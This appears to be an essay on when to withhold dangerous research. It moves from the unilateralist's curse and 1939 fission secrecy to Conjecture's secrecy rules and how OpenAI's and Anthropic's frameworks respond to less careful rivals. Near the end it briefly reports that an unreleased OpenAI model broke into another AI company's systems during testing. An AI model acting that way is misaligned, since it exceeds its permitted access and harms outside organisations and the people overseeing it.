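An idea that a researcher finds online may be there because someone misjudged its danger. Suppose an idea is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and ten people have found it. Each judges it independently, is right nine times out of ten, and publishes it if it seems safe. At least one of them will almost certainly publish a safe idea, but there is also a 65 percent chance that at least one will publish a dangerous one. Learning that someone has published therefore lowers the probability of danger only from 50 percent to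 39 percent.

Learning that exactly one of the ten had published would be alarming, because most of them would have published a safe idea. But the researcher can see only the one article, not the nine decisions against publishing. In practice, silence is also harder to interpret than in this example, since people also leave ideas unpublished because they are busy or bored. And some authors never consider the danger, which was probably true of whoever guessed at refund fraud in a forum thread.

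Prior circulation is weak evidence that an idea is harmless, but it can be good evidence that one more article would do little extra harm, if the people who would misuse the idea have already read an earlier one. A researcher who confuses these two claims may repeat someone else's mistake of publishing a hazardous idea and add to the harm.

### Physicists and the chain reaction

In 1939 a group of physicists tried to agree to keep quiet about an idea that several teams were about to reach. The historian Spencer Weart reconstructed the attempt in *Scientists with a Secret* (1976). Chemists in Berlin had just discovered fission, in which a uranium atom splits after a neutron hits it. If each split released more neutrons, those could split other atoms, and the resulting chain reaction might make a bomb possible.

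On 2 February Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose team he expected to look for these neutrons. Szilard warned of bombs in the hands of certain governments, raised the possibility of keeping such results out of the journals, and said he would cable later. Joliot's team had received no cable when it found the neutrons and published the discovery in *Nature* in March. Szilard's and Enrico Fermi's teams at Columbia University also found them but asked their journal to delay the papers.

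At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a proposal to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Joliot's team replied that the idea was "very reasonable but comes too late", since an American news service had already told the press about work by Richard Roberts in Washington. The Americans answered that Roberts had found something else, a small number of neutrons that emerge after a delay, which they considered harmless. Joliot decided to publish anyway. The Columbia papers and a second French paper came out in April. The French paper estimated that each split nucleus released about 3.5 neutrons.

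Joliot said he published because the information was already public, but the press had reported a different result from the one that worried Szilard. He probably had other reasons, including competition for credit and a belief in open science. His decision also helped make publication look inevitable, because the Columbia teams had been willing to wait and published after he refused to. Their papers are therefore poor evidence that the result would have come out without him.

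A Soviet team outside the proposed agreement measured the neutrons independently that spring, so withholding the result in Paris and New York might not have kept it secret for long. Even a few months of delay might have been useful, though. Within days of the second French paper, physicists in Germany had written to their government about nuclear energy, and G. P. Thomson in Britain was soon urging his government to obtain uranium.

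The physicists did better the following year, after war had begun. In the spring of 1940, the Columbia group found that pure graphite absorbs very few neutrons, so it could be used to build a reactor. Szilard wanted to withhold the figure. Fermi thought this was absurd, but their senior colleague George Pegram sided with Szilard. In Germany, Walther Bothe later measured less pure graphite and got a much higher figure, and the German project relied on heavy water, which was scarce.

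Szilard believed that publishing the American measurement would have corrected the German mistake. Some historians doubt that it would have changed much. Another German physicist had already identified impurities as the problem, and army officials apparently thought that purifying enough graphite would cost too much.

In the summer of 1940, the physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee to review American papers on uranium before journals printed them. The committee came too late to stop a June paper on the first element heavier than uranium, and British physicists protested its publication. After that, most authors cooperated. Journals recorded when each withheld paper had arrived, and printed several after the war with the original date. Joliot's team had left a sealed description of its reactor work with the French Academy of Sciences in October 1939. These arrangements removed much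 of the incentive to race, because authors no longer lost credit by waiting. The war and the small number of journals also helped, whereas AI researchers today can post a paper online without asking any editor.

However, the silence also drew attention to the research. Early in 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded to his work on uranium. He found no response, but noticed that the best-known American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, and concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb. In April he wrote to Stalin. By then Soviet spies had already reported on British plans for a bomb, according to David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), so it is unclear how much the letter influenced the decision to start a Soviet project.

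Physicists had published about a hundred papers on fission in 1939, so Flyorov noticed when the famous names disappeared from the journals. He could infer from their absence that a bomb was worth pursuing, but not how to make one.

### Rules for keeping quiet

The physicists worked out their rules by cable in the middle of a race, but some AI researchers have tried to write theirs in advance. Conjecture, an AI company, has an internal policy covering ideas that might speed up the development of very powerful AI. It published the policy so that outsiders could hold the company to account and other organisations could suggest improvements.

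Conjecture labels each project secret, private or public. Staff may discuss a secret project only with people on a written list, and any project that could conceivably advance AI capabilities is secret by default. Before a private project becomes public, everyone working on it and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must agree.

Conjecture does not assume that a published idea is harmless. Its employees may not reveal that it uses, or is even interested in, a published technique for training models faster, because this would draw attention to the technique.

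Conjecture limits who knows each secret because large groups are bad at keeping secrets. If each of 30 people has a 99 percent chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 74 percent. It is 21 percent if each person is 95 percent reliable, and 4 percent if each is 90 percent reliable. This is the same arithmetic as the unilateralist's curse, applied to leaks instead of deliberate decisions.

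Requiring everyone to agree before publication creates the opposite problem. If ten people each independently have a 10 percent chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless result, the chance that at least one of them blocks it is about 65 percent. That risk may be acceptable when publishing a harmful result could be catastrophic, but it would be too high for most research.

Conjecture also considered what an employee should do when an outsider mentions an idea related to a secret project. The employee should not discuss the project but is free to find out how far the outsider has developed the idea. This is a sensible way to learn how soon someone else might publish without hastening it.

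A different rule covers what researchers tell each other in confidence. Some of them use the word "exfohazard" for information that does no harm to the person who knows it but becomes dangerous once it is widely known. If a colleague tells you something they consider an exfohazard, the rule is that you keep it to yourself even if you think they are wrong. Otherwise researchers who disagree about the danger could not safely talk to each other, and nobody knows in advance whose view is closest to the truth.

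Under an exception to the rule, you may share the idea if you already knew it or later discover it through your own work. Otherwise, anyone could silence you about a whole subject just by declaring it dangerous. The exception still lets colleagues confide in you without making you more likely to publish.

It is hard to judge whether you found an idea independently, though, because a hint can steer your research towards it and leave you believing you found it unaided. One suggestion is to replace the yes-or-no exception with a time limit. If you would have found the idea within a week, your colleague's warning binds you for a week. This would bring the rule close to the delay model, but few people can estimate how long they would have taken to find something they have already been told.

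The exception also doesn't depend on whether publishing is safe. If ten people discover a dangerous idea separately, the exception leaves all ten free to publish, and the unilateralist's curse applies in full. The rule protects trust between colleagues, but a researcher still needs another way to decide whether to publish the idea.

Some AI safety researchers would keep almost all ideas about AI private, including ideas that are already partly public. Others reply that people can't think well about a problem in isolation and that newcomers overestimate how useful their ideas would be to leading companies. These critics say the companies have plenty of ideas and mostly need to find out which ones work. If that is right, an untested suggestion is usually safe to discuss.

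### When rivals have weaker safeguards

AI companies face the same problem when they decide how well to protect a model against misuse. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to prove that they were. Fortune (2025) reported that this provision was among those that drew criticism.

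Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. In its May 2025 policy, it still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pausing if it could not implement adequate protections in time. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit alone to the industry-wide measures.

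Anthropic reasons that the danger to society depends on the combined actions of all developers. If a careful company paused while others went ahead, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when many organisations can build powerful AI, how they build it matters enormously.

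George's colleague argued similarly that the work would go on regardless, and that it was better to have someone with scruples doing it. But the colleague had a stronger case, because there was only one post and George would have kept a more zealous chemist out of it. Careful and careless AI companies can operate at the same time, so one doesn't displace the other, and each may speed up to keep pace. The careful company's presence helps only if its research, example and political influence outweigh this pressure, and its leaders have a large financial interest in believing that they do.

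Clauses that depend on rivals can also increase risk step by step. Suppose two companies block 95 and 90 percent of dangerous requests, and a newcomer releases a model that blocks only 50 percent. Under a clause like OpenAI's, both companies could consider lowering their rates to just above 50 percent. The requirement to stay safer than the rival stops them from undercutting each other, but the least careful developer sets the minimum for everyone. If the newcomer's model is open-weight, nobody can withdraw it, so the minimum stays low until a model with even weaker safeguards lowers it again.

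OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent much of this, provided the company applies it strictly. But the condition becomes easier to meet as the rest of the world gets more dangerous, because the same relaxation then adds proportionally less risk. It also requires OpenAI to judge whether misusers know of the newcomer's model and can easily switch to it. Even without the special clause, the group that reviews OpenAI's safeguards considers the baseline risk from other companies' models.

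Anthropic has added some checks. If it justifies going ahead partly by pointing to rivals' risks when the industry as a whole is very dangerous, it must publish how its safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison with rivals plays a major part in the decision, the board and a separate trust that oversees the company must approve. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk others impose. These steps make it harder for the company to obscure a large total risk by saying it adds little, but they don't limit the total risk.

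The company has also made promises that work in the opposite direction. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparably advanced model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their precautions and delay its own work if necessary. If all ten laboratories in the earlier example made this promise and could check on each other, each could hold back without fearing that the rest would go ahead. But if even one laboratory refused, or had safeguards that nobody could verify, the promise would no longer bind the others.

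Anthropic promises to delay in one other situation, when it has a clear lead in developing an extremely capable model, but only until it no longer believes the lead is significant. A rival can therefore end this commitment by catching up, even if its own precautions are poor. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it does not promise to.

OpenAI's clause may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework. One of its unreleased models had broken into another AI company's systems during testing, and a forthcoming model, Astra, seemed close to the framework's highest danger level for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still applying the framework on 1 September, when it placed Astra at that level.

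OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also proposes slowing the most advanced AI development through joint action by the leading laboratories, together with government measures that change their incentives and help them monitor each other. Government measures could constrain a laboratory that ignores every voluntary norm, provided that it works in a country that enforces those measures.
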